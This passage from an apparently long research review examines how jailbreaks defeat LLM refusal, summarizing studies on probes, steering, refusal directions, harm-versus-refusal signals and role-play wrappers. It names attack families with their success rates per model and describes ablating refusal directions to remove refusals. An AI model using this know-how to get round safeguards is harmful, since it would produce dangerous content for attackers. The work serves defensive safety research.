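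Proponents of this view argue that a model learns to be helpful in many separate ways, such as completing code, continuing stories, following formatting instructions and translating. In ordinary use, each gives the model a good reason to answer, and a jailbreak can exploit any of them. Safety training then counteracts these habits, but mostly for attacks that developers already know about. The model could therefore have roughly as many weaknesses as it has ways of being helpful.

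### Probes that miss unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this directly in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025). They rewrote 300 harmful requests with each of 35 attack methods, including personas, encodings, altered spelling, imposed formats, faked dialogues and optimised suffixes. They ran the rewritten and original requests, 10,800 prompts in all, on five open models. A language model trained as a judge decided which answers fulfilled the requests.

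Different attacks worked best on different models. Asking for an encyclopedia article worked best on Gemma 7B, succeeding about 35% of the time. Personas worked best on Llama 3.1 8B (40%) and Ministral 8B (over 90%), while dictating how the answer should begin worked best on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B.

The researchers then trained probes to predict, from the activation at the last token of the prompt, whether a jailbreak would succeed. They used one linear type (logistic regression) and two non-linear types (a small neural network and a small transformer), each trained on equal numbers of successes and failures. Non-linear probes can detect patterns that no single direction captures, so they might find a shared signal that a linear probe would miss.

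When the test prompts came from the same attack methods as the training prompts, accuracy ranged from 70% to 89%, and every type of probe exceeded 80% on both Llama models and Ministral. The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks, left one out of training at a time, and tested the probe on the one left out. The table gives the average accuracy for the linear probe and the small network, compared with 50% for guessing.

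| Model | All attempts that succeeded | Linear probe: known attacks | Linear probe: unseen attack | Small network: known attacks | Small network: unseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 77% | 47% | 75% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 87% | 62% | 86% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 83% | 64% | 81% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | 89% | 79% | 87% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 81% | 41% | 81% | 51% |

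On models other than Ministral, every type of probe averaged below 65%, and many individual tests fell below chance. A probe scores below chance when the pattern it learned points the wrong way for the new attack. In the toy model from the first section, suppose a probe learns from a persona attack that succeeds at (3, 1) and fails at (5, 2). The probe scores each point by its dot product with the difference, (−2, −1). The success scores −7 and the failure −12, so the probe predicts success above the midpoint, −9.5. A second attack succeeds at (4, 5) and fails at (5, −1). The probe scores its success at −13 and its failure at −9, so it gets both wrong.

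Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt. But probes can also fail to transfer for other reasons, such as small training sets, and balancing successes against failures left only roughly a thousand usable prompts for Gemma. The researchers used "universal" to mean features simple enough for current probes to find, and said that a shared representation might exist that their probes missed.

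Ministral is an exception. Kirch and colleagues describe it as lacking explicit safety training, and it was by far the easiest of their five models to jailbreak. The models in which Ball and colleagues found that jailbreak vectors transfer well were also easy to jailbreak. Perhaps attacks work similarly in weakly defended models because they have few defenses to overcome, and diverge once safety training blocks the easiest method. Nobody has tested this on matched models, and the two studies used different methods. Their results differ most for Qwen, where transfer was nearly perfect in Qwen1.5 14B under steering but worst in Qwen2.5 7B under probing.

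### Steering with the probes

A probe may detect something that accompanies jailbreak success without causing it, so Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the model. They shifted the activations in a middle layer towards or away from what the probe associated with successful jailbreaks, and kept only shifts that left the model's score on a general knowledge test about the same. They then tested the steered model on 100 plain harmful requests.

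Without steering, the five models complied with 21% of these on average. Steering with the small network raised compliance to 41% in one direction and lowered it to 5% in the other. Steering with the linear probe had weaker effects, raising it to 28% and lowering it to 15%. One round of ordinary safety training on the same data lowered compliance to 12%.

The probes therefore found something that affects whether the model complies. But the experiment doesn't show that each attack has its own mechanism, because the researchers steered with a probe trained on all the attacks together and tested it on requests with no jailbreak. Training a probe on persona attacks and testing it on cipher attacks would have addressed that question. If anything, the success of one pooled probe in both directions fits the one-mechanism view slightly better.

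The claim that the relevant features are non-linear also depends on the set-up. The results supporting it came from probes trained on activations averaged over all layers. When the researchers trained and steered at a single middle layer, without the knowledge-test condition, the linear probe worked better, raising compliance to 33%. The small network raised it only to 22%, barely above the level without steering. So the advantage of non-linear probes is not a firm reason to dismiss tests that use single vectors.

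### Mechanisms found in single families

Some researchers have traced how a single family of attacks works. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) analysed 1,000 successful jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to each later part of the text in turn and counted how many jailbreaks then failed. The important route was the short one from the suffix to the few marker tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. Blocking it stopped the model from opening with agreement, although the suffix's influence went beyond the first word of the answer.

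*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) studies a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue a text. The researchers switched off attention heads one at a time. The attack succeeded more often without some heads, which they called safety heads, and less often without others, which they called continuation heads. *ASGuard* (2025) looks for the heads that make a model vulnerable to one attack, rewording a request in the past tense, and finds that they differ between models.

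Each account is specific enough to suggest a fix for the family of jailbreaks it covers. But the accounts don't establish whether other families use the same parts of the model, since a head that matters for suffixes might matter for personas too. He and colleagues did compare how attacks affected two heads in Llama 2, and found that they affected them in different combinations.

The newest evidence that jailbreaks work in different ways comes from current models. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares the hundred most likely first tokens of a model's answer to a plain request with those for its jailbroken version. It sorts the cases where an attack made a risky first token the most likely one into three kinds. In some, the token was already risky for the plain request. In others, it was among the original hundred but became risky only in the context of the attack. In the rest,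 it was not among the original hundred.

Across the same nine attack techniques, 76% of Gemma 4's cases involved a new opening, while 57% of Qwen 3.8's involved an existing opening that became risky. In the older Gemma 3, 43% of cases involved a new opening, 38% an existing opening that became risky, and 19% an opening that was already risky. The same attacks can therefore affect models differently. However, the classification is based on the openings a model considers, and the researchers do not interpret it as explaining what causes each jailbreak.

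### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Each jailbreak may have its own cause, and averaging over many jailbreaks would hide the differences. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) therefore look for the smallest internal change that makes one particular jailbreak fail. Their method, LOCA, needs a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version of it that the model answers.

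LOCA first matches the tokens of the jailbreak to those of the plain request, which the model refuses. Because the two prompts differ in length, LOCA repeats or skips tokens in the plain request until it is as long as the jailbreak. The markers before the answer are identical in both prompts, so LOCA matches them one to one. Each jailbreak token then corresponds to a token in the refused prompt from which LOCA can copy.

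LOCA then needs to know which change would help most. It measures the gap between the model's predictions for the first token of its answer in the two cases, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they separate. The candidate changes are the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which corresponds to a direction $v$. Trying every feature at every token would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each from the slope of the gap:

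$$d(i, v) = \Big[\nabla_{h_i}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{plain}} \,\|\, p_{\text{jailbreak}}\big)\cdot v\Big]\;\Big[\big(h^{\text{plain}}_{m(i)} - h_i\big)\cdot v\Big]$$

Here $h_i$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, and $h^{\text{plain}}_{m(i)}$ is the activation at its partner token. The first bracket is how fast the gap changes as the feature strengthens, and the second is how far the feature would move. Their product predicts the change in the gap.

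Suppose a jailbreak token is at (3, 1) in the toy model and its partner is at (5, 2), with one feature for each entry. If the gap shrinks by 0.8 for each unit added to the first entry and by 0.3 for each unit added to the second, then copying the partner's first entry is predicted to change the gap by −0.8 × 2 = −1.6, and copying its second entry by −0.3 × 1 = −0.3. LOCA therefore changes only the first entry, moving the token to (5, 1).

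Each change alters what the model's later layers compute, so LOCA recalculates all the estimates before choosing the next change. It repeats this up to 20 times. On Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.81, with the largest errors in the earliest layer tested.

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks from the collection that Kirch and colleagues built. On Llama, it restored refusal after an average of six to eight changes, and from layer 7 it did so every time. It needed about nine changes on Gemma 3 27B, ten on Qwen3 8B and twelve on Gemma 2 2B, in each case only from a later layer onwards. Two earlier methods that the researchers adapted for comparison generally failed even after 20 changes. Those methods rank features once and average the slopes over all tokens. LOCA instead recalculates and estimates token by token, and it performed worse when the researchers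 removed either step.

#### The firearms case

In one case that Kumar and Ahuja interpret in detail, a persona attack led Llama to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, at a marker token just before the answer. The other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the persona worked by both suppressing the harm feature and making the request resemble an ordinary coding task.

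This finding supports the many-mechanisms view. Ball and colleagues found that most jailbreaks lower the harm signal, but the coding feature is specific to this persona, and an appeal to authority or a translation would probably not raise it.

The same jailbreak was much harder to explain at layer 3, where LOCA needed five changes. They involved features for generic text, for newsletters and website cookies, and for full stops in descriptions of chemical companies. The last change, after which the model refused, strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja say they have probably misinterpreted it. They read the first change as a sign that the model treated an instruction to invent missing facts as harmless, but a feature with no clear pattern is weak evidence for that.

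#### What the small changes establish

LOCA's measure of success covers only the first token of the answer. In about 10% of Llama's successful jailbreaks, the answer began with the same word as the refusal, because the model refused briefly before complying or because the attack dictated the opening. In these cases, LOCA has almost no first-token difference to use. They are concentrated in a few attack types, so the method is weakest for those types. The researchers also checked complete answers from 50 Llama jailbreaks after 20 changes, and LOCA still beat the other methods.

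Kumar and Ahuja's tests of other ways of matching tokens raised a more serious problem for the many-mechanisms reading. Pairing the jailbreak's tokens with randomly chosen tokens of the plain request worked as well as aligning them carefully. They suggest that most tokens of a refused request carry the same safety information, so copying from any of them will do. If so, some of LOCA's changes may restore refusal by copying in a general harm signal, without reversing what the jailbreak did.

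*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) also reports less variety than the firearms case suggests. The 25 features its method ranked highest on Llama 3.1 8B all weakened when a jailbreak was added to a harmful request, and only six were active in any of the jailbroken training examples. Jailbreaks seemed to work by suppressing features that the plain request had activated rather than by adding new ones. These researchers, too, found individual features hard to interpret as explanations of behaviour.

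Interpreting one jailbreak by hand can show only that a mixed cause is possible. Applying LOCA to every jailbreak family and comparing the results would be more informative. If ciphers, personas and suffixes consistently required changes to different features, that would be strong evidence for separate weaknesses.

### Several directions for refusal

The many-mechanisms view is more plausible if refusal has several parts, since an attack could target any of them. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for such parts in what a model learns from safety training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further to refuse known jailbreaks, which reduced the average harmfulness score of its answers from 0.65 to 0.05, and compared its activations before and after this training.

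They fitted a matrix $W$ that maps the old activations as closely as possible to the new ones. If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every activation unchanged, so $W - I$ describes the change. A standard decomposition splits this change into perpendicular directions, ordered by the size of the change along each.

The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse and responded mainly to harmful subject matter. Several smaller directions responded to features of particular attacks. At layer 14, one responded to words that set up a fictional or hypothetical scene, and it weakened the main refusal direction in later layers. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in persona attacks, and strengthened the main refusal direction. Both effects were modest. On the researchers' measure, the largest direction at layer 14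 contributed 0.52 to the main direction at layer 25, compared with −0.11 for the fictional-scene direction and 0.09 for the ChatGPT direction.

Pan and colleagues then removed one small direction, which responded to a combination of cues typical of prompts rewritten by an attacking model. The trained model stopped refusing those prompts but still refused the other families. When they removed the main direction at layer 25, it lost all ability to refuse. I know of no clearer demonstration in this literature that a model's defence against one family can be removed separately, though it shows what one model learned from extra training, not how the attacks worked before that training.

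That result is relevant to the working definition of a wrong-trigger vulnerability. The extra training had taught the model to refuse partly because prompts looked like known attacks, not only because the requests were harmful. When Pan and colleagues had another model reword jailbreaks to avoid the learned cues, 30% of the reworded jailbreaks succeeded even after the safety training included 160 such examples. With the same number of examples, no other attack in the comparison succeeded more than 5% of the time.

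Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions in another way. Instead of averaging activations, they used an optimiser to find directions with the right effects. Adding such a direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests. Removing it had to make the model answer harmful ones while leaving its harmless answers unchanged. They found whole regions of suitable directions, which they call cones:

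$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The vectors $b_1$ to $b_N$ are at right angles to one another, and any combination of them with no negative weights also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the direction (3, 1) is inside the cone and (−1, 2) is outside it. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the effect weakened with more dimensions, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

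Directions at right angles can still be parts of one mechanism. Removing the direction (1, 0) from an activation doesn't change its second entry at that layer, but later layers may use the first entry to compute the second. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction weakened another at right angles to it in later layers. They therefore count two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the other as strong as before at every layer examined.

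Several directions passed. Each new one was less effective than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together made the model comply more often. Removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the standard refusal direction. Removing several standard directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is good evidence that more than one component contributes to refusal.

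It is less clear whether ordinary jailbreaks exploit those parts separately. The researchers found a suffix that suppressed one of the independent directions and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, but they had optimised it to suppress that direction. They also trained all their directions towards the same target answers, generated using the standard refusal direction, and acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

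Joad and colleagues found separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and their results offer a way to explain how refusal could have both a single control and many parts. On a mixed set of prompts that Gemma 2 9B had refused, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal changed at most 14% of the refusals, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds changed 81%. The low figures for the safety directions are hard to reconcile with the same study's finding that removing one of them made safety refusals collapse. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found that the directions draw on a small core of shared features and a long tail of features specific to a topic or style of refusal. An attack on the core would then work more broadly than an attack on the tail.

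In models that reason in writing before they answer, refusal depends on the written reasoning as well as the activations, so an attack could in principle work through either. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested such models on 100 harmful requests that they refused. Steering the activations had less effect when the researchers kept the original reasoning in place, and reasoning written under steering still influenced the answer after the steering had stopped.

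### What to expect from a fix

If different families of jailbreaks exploit different weaknesses, training a model to resist some families should do little to protect it against a new one. Developers could expect to need more repairs as the number of attacks grows, and a high score against known jailbreaks would be weak evidence that a model resists unknown ones.

Kirch and colleagues' probes come closest to confirming that different jailbreaks exploit different weaknesses, and Gao and colleagues' boundary defence partly fits this view. Pan and colleagues varied the number of examples of each attack in the safety training, measured how often the attacks still succeeded, and found that protection can develop unevenly.

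| Attack | Before training | 10 examples of each | 40 examples of each | 160 examples of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fiction | 61% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed text | 78% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Rewriting by an attacking model | 82% | 75% | 17% | 5% |
| Rewording to avoid learned cues | 77% | 78% | 52% | 30% |

Training the model to refuse ten examples of each attack stopped nested-fiction jailbreaks but barely affected prompts rewritten by an attacking model. A single repair that worked equally well against every attack would not produce this difference. But the training set included all the attacks at once, so these results cannot show whether learning to refuse one kind helped the model refuse another.

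If every family of jailbreaks had its own mechanism, transfer between families should be rare. The clearest evidence against this prediction is that jailbreak vectors transferred in the models that Ball and colleagues steered. Kirch and colleagues' own data also contain some evidence against it. The accuracy of their linear probes on new attacks varied widely around the average, exceeding 80% in about a third of the tests on the two Llama models, nearly half of those on Ministral and none of those on Qwen. The successes would be less surprising if some families shared a weakness and others did not, because a probe's performance would then depend on whether its training data included a related attack.

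## The case that jailbreaks fall into a few groups by the stage they disrupt

The few-stages view could explain why fixes and probes transfer between some families of jailbreaks but not others. It groups attacks, however different they look, by the step of the refusal process they disrupt: recognizing that the request is harmful, carrying that signal forward to the point where the answer begins, or refusing.

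Researchers can check this inside a model. An attack that disrupts a late step should leave the earlier signals intact, so when a jailbroken model complies, its internal signals should sometimes still mark the request as harmful.

### Two early schemes

The idea that jailbreaks come in a few kinds predates these measurements. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced them to two failures of safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker can tell the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Training rewards the model for following harmless instructions like this, and in ordinary writing a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic opening, so the model tends to go on to give the harmful answer. The second failure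 is mismatched generalisation. Initial training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an encoding in which it never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, leading models of early 2023, with 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. When told to begin its reply with an agreeable opening, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests, against 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting. Rules that banned the usual refusal phrases worked on 25%, while the reversed rules worked on none. The best evidence for mismatched generalisation is that GPT-4 could read requests in a standard text encoding and complied with 34%, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo could make little of them and gave unclear replies to 91%.

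Claude v1.3 refused every persona attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded. Combined attacks worked best, and the strongest succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude.

Wei and colleagues inferred all of this from models' replies to prompts, without access to the models' activations, and acknowledged that they could confirm their explanations only indirectly. Researchers still use the two categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them according to the domains of language that training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation with compound attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

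Jacob Pfau's short online post *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* divides attacks differently, into cognition attacks and generalisation attacks. Cognition attacks exploit the particular circuits a model has formed, using inputs that recombine useful circuits in pathological ways. Generalisation attacks exploit situations that training left unspecified. For instance, a model trained on sincere questions has no settled behaviour for a user who says that someone will kill them unless they get a dangerous answer. Pfau expected more ordinary training data to steadily reduce generalisation attacks, but found its effect on cognition attacks less clear. Pfau also expected rewording or filtering the input to help against many cognition attacks but do little against generalisation attacks.

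The two schemes classify encoded requests differently. Wei and colleagues attribute these attacks to a gap in the coverage of safety training, while Pfau lists encodings as cognition attacks, alongside optimised suffixes. The text of an attack cannot settle its cause, but the model's activations might help. If safety training never covered some form of request, the model should not represent a harmful request in that form as harmful. If objectives compete, the model should represent the harm but fail to refuse. Telling these cases apart requires measuring harm and refusal separately in the activations.

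### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, took both readings in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first found that the models refused fewer plainly harmful requests when the marker tokens between the request and the answer were deleted. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3, and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. The deletion left the request intact, so Zhao and colleagues suspected that a model detects harm by the end of the request and forms its refusal only while processing the markers. But the models had not been trained on prompts without markers, and the unfamiliar format could weaken refusal by itself, so Zhao and colleagues needed a better test.

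They turned to the cases where a model gets it wrong. At the last token of the request, and again at the last marker before the answer, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. Then they scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

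A positive score means that the activation $h$ is nearer to those of the refused harmful requests. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, because they separate harm from refusal. At the end of the request, the answered harmful requests scored positive on average and the refused harmless ones negative, so the score tracked harm. Just before the answer, the signs reversed, and the score tracked whether the model would refuse. This held in all three models, though Llama 2 showed a strong refusal signal only in its later layers.

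The refused harmless requests are wrong-trigger vulnerabilities. Llama 3 refused a question about how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. The harm signal was low for requests like this, so something else must have triggered the refusal.

#### The reply-inversion experiment

These are correlations, and the obvious causal test, adding each direction to the model, does not separate the two signals because both can cause refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The two directions are nevertheless nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

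Zhao and colleagues therefore built a task in which registering harm and refusing call for different words. After each request they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for a word of agreement. Then they steered the activations and watched the answer. The pattern in Qwen2 was:

| Request | Steering | Answer |
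|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Shifts to Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Mostly stays No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Shifts to No |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Mostly stays Certainly |

The two directions have opposite effects on the same harmless request, so they cannot be one signal read in two places. The other models gave similar results. The separation is imperfect, though. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", so this direction can also change an answer about harm. Zhao and colleagues think the refusal direction mainly carries surface cues for refusing. A direction that favours words like "No" over words like "Certainly", whatever the question, would fit every row of the table.

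Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained models to comply with harmful requests, using between 50 and 400 examples. The models began to comply with new harmful requests too, but the harm scores of those requests barely changed, so a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still recognizing them as harmful.

#### What jailbreaks do to each signal

Zhao and colleagues then measured both scores for jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes, persuasion, or templates (stock prompts with a slot for the request). Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero but often left the harm score high. Some persuasion prompts pushed the harm score itself below zero, so the model no longer represented the request as harmful.

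The researchers also used the harm score as a detector, called Latent Guard, and its hit rates give a rough measure of how often successful jailbreaks leave that score high. It flagged 91 to 100% of successful suffix jailbreaks, depending on the model, but only 42 to 75% of persuasion ones. It flagged every successful template jailbreak in the two Llama models but just 54% in Qwen2. The families differ only by degree in which step they break, and the step a family mainly breaks can change from one model to the next.

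The persuasion result does not fit the older scheme well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* gives appeals to an educational or research purpose as examples of competing objectives. If that is right, the model should still represent the request as harmful, but in many of Zhao and colleagues' persuasion cases it did not. Persuasion may work partly by changing what the request appears to be, not only by giving the model a reason to help.

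Recognition also varies more than refusal with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the harmfulness directions for other kinds of harm, while the refusal direction for that category had an average similarity of 0.89 to the other refusal directions. Several harm signals seem to feed a more uniform refusal signal. An attack on recognition might then work for only some kinds of harm, whereas an attack on refusal should work for nearly all of them.

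Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They studied models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and detected refusals by looking for stock phrases. They say that larger models may encode the two concepts differently.

### A map with two axes

When harm and refusal are measured separately, each prompt can be plotted on a plane, and jailbreaks can be grouped by where they fall. In *HARC* (July 2026), Chua, Wu and colleagues plotted three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B this way: persona framing, iterative rewriting (in which an attacking model keeps rephrasing the request) and code obfuscation. They measured the two directions at the same tokens as Zhao and colleagues, and plotted only successful jailbreaks.

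They also followed the model into its answer. For this they built new directions from the first 32 tokens of three kinds of text: refusals, harmless answers, and harmful answers that they obtained by removing the refusal direction. With $\bar h$ as the average activation over those tokens,

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{answer}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{answer}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

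The map at layer 27 of 32 looks like this:

| Prompt | Harm, end of message | Refusal, before the answer | Both signals, during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Low | Low | Low |
| Plain harmful | High | High | High |
| Persona framing | High | Low | High |
| Iterative rewriting | Negative | High | High |
| Code obfuscation | Low | Low | Moderate |

Persona framing fits a failure at a late step, where the model represents the request as harmful but does not refuse it. Code obfuscation fits a failure at the first step, since the model represents the obfuscated prompt much as it does harmless ones. Mismatched generalisation would also predict this if safety training rarely includes harmful requests written as code.

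Iterative rewriting is unusual because it drives the harm signal below that of harmless prompts, yet the refusal signal is active and the model still complies. This combination should not occur if harm simply triggers refusal and refusal decides the answer. It is probably not a quirk of one measurement, because in He and colleagues' study of attention heads, the same kind of prompt also left refusal at full strength in Llama 2 and activated the compliance head. So something else can override an active refusal signal, and a map with only harm and refusal axes does not include it.

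The layer used for the map matters too. In Llama 3.1, the harm and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12, where the plane they span is nearly a line, and most distinct in the late layers. Chua and colleagues checked the other layers and found the same signatures over a wide band. Persona prompts activated the harm direction from about layer 12 to layer 28, rewritten prompts stayed negative on it almost throughout, and code prompts stayed near zero.

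The results are less clear in the second model, Qwen2.5 7B. Code obfuscation again overlaps with harmless prompts, but persona and rewriting prompts both have moderate to high readings on both axes, with persona closer to the plain harmful requests. Chua and colleagues count this as a replication, which is true for code obfuscation, but the clear opposition between persona and rewriting has so far been found in only one model. They also analyzed the directions themselves in Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, and found that how far harm and refusal separate before the answer varies by model family.

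#### Harm recognition during the answer

With persona framing and rewriting, the harm signal is strong once the model starts producing the harmful text, regardless of its strength at the end of the prompt. With code obfuscation, the signal recovers less and settles in a separate region between harmless and harmful. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model represents the harm in what it is writing, but too late to change its response. They use this finding to train models to keep the harm and refusal signals together, the method their paper is named after.

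The late recovery of the refusal signal calls for more caution than that of the harm signal. The researchers built the refusal direction for answers by subtracting harmful answers from refusals, so a harmful answer ought to score low on it. They also read each type of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, because different attacks express the signals at different points, and this makes a recovery easier to find. The recovery of the harm signal is easier to accept, since a harmful answer should resemble other harmful text, and it agrees with He and colleagues' observation that some jailbroken models begin to refuse and then answer.

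### The link between harm and refusal in role-play

If a model internally registers a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it, the failure lies somewhere between those two steps. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied that link in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, using four role-play wrappers, templates that surround a request with a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B on two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The wrappers cut refusal rates from 41–99%, depending on the model and collection, to 0–10%.

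For each harmful request they wrote a harmless partner on the same topic and in the same form. Subtracting the average activation of the partners from that of the harmful requests gives a contrast. They measured the contrast twice, over the tokens of the request itself and over the marker tokens that open the answer, each time with and without role-play. If $r$ is the contrast without role-play and $\delta$ the contrast with it, the share that survives is

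$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

They call this share harmfulness retention at the request and refusal transfer at the start of the answer. A score of 1 means that role-play left the contrast as strong as before along the original direction, and 0 means that nothing remains along it. In the toy model, let $r$ = (3, 1) in both places. If role-play turns the contrast at the request into (2.4, 0.8), retention is (2.4×3 + 0.8×1)/10 = 0.8. If it turns the contrast at the start of the answer into (0.6, −0.8), transfer is (0.6×3 − 0.8×1)/10 = 0.1. The second contrast is shorter than $r$ and points in a different direction, and either change alone would lower the score.

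The real scores are similar. The table shows their averages on AdvBench over the last quarter of the layers, split by whether role-play removed the refusal.

| Model | Retention, refusal removed | Retention, refusal kept | Transfer, refusal removed | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
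| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | none refused | 0.07 | none refused |

Retention is about the same whether the attack succeeds or fails, but transfer is two to three times higher when the model still refuses. We can therefore learn little about whether role-play will work from the strength of the harm signal at the request, but a good deal from how much of it reaches the start of the answer. The difference in transfer remained when the researchers used a common reference for both groups and dropped wrappers with very few surviving refusals, and it also appeared on HarmBench.

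High retention is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a transformer processes text from left to right, and words placed after a request cannot change the activations of the request's own tokens. The wrappers' closing instructions come after the request, so they could not have lowered the harm signal there. Chowdhury and colleagues note this, and they describe their finding as a pattern across positions without claiming to have identified how one signal reaches the other. In three of the four models, the plain prompts also carried a system message that the wrapped prompts lacked, but Gemma, which had no system message in either condition, showed the same pattern.

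#### Repairing the refusal

To test the causal role of the start of the answer, the researchers added $r - \delta$, which role-play had removed, back to the activations of the opening markers at a single layer. They call this repair. They also did the opposite to plain harmful requests, counteracting the component along $r$ to see whether the refusal would disappear. The table gives the range, across wrappers, of the best result for each on AdvBench.

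| Model | Role-play prompts refused after repair | Plain harmful requests no longer refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 95–96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92–100% | 65–76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71–100% | 92–93% |
| Qwen3 14B | up by 0.2 to 100 points | up by 6 points |

All the role-play prompts had escaped refusal before the repair. The repair worked on every wrapper in Llama. In Qwen3, it restored nearly all refusals for two wrappers but essentially none for a third, so the same repair does not always work even within one family of attacks.

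These results are best cases, because Chowdhury and colleagues tried many layers and strengths and tested each direction on the same requests they had used to build it. They call the sweeps exploratory. The ablation figures for the first three models come from settings strong enough to reverse the component along $r$, not just remove it. Because $r$ is close to an ordinary refusal direction, adding some of it back would probably produce refusals whatever had gone wrong earlier. The repair shows that the start of the answer controls refusal in these models, but not that role-play works by interrupting a signal on its way there.

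The researchers used a stricter method to study parts of the wrappers, fixing their settings before testing on held-out requests. Averaged over three models, the persona, the scenario or the closing instructions alone raised harmful compliance by only 4 to 13 percentage points from a base of 14%. All three together raised it to 80%. Steering against the scenario's effect, with the closing instructions present and no persona, reduced harmful compliance in all four models, by 13 to 72 points. The same steering raised refusals of matched harmless requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma, so it made the models more cautious in general.

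In Llama, replacing the output of three attention heads at layer 15 with their output in the absence of the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56 points. Replacing random groups of heads did not have the same effect. For the closing instructions, the MLP step at layer 10 had the largest effect, cutting compliance by 33 points. Both parts of the wrapper therefore weaken refusal at the same place in the text, but through different components. If that is typical, a "stage" is a convenient grouping of several mechanisms, and fixing one may leave the others exploitable.

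### Attention heads that attacks suppress, and heads they do not

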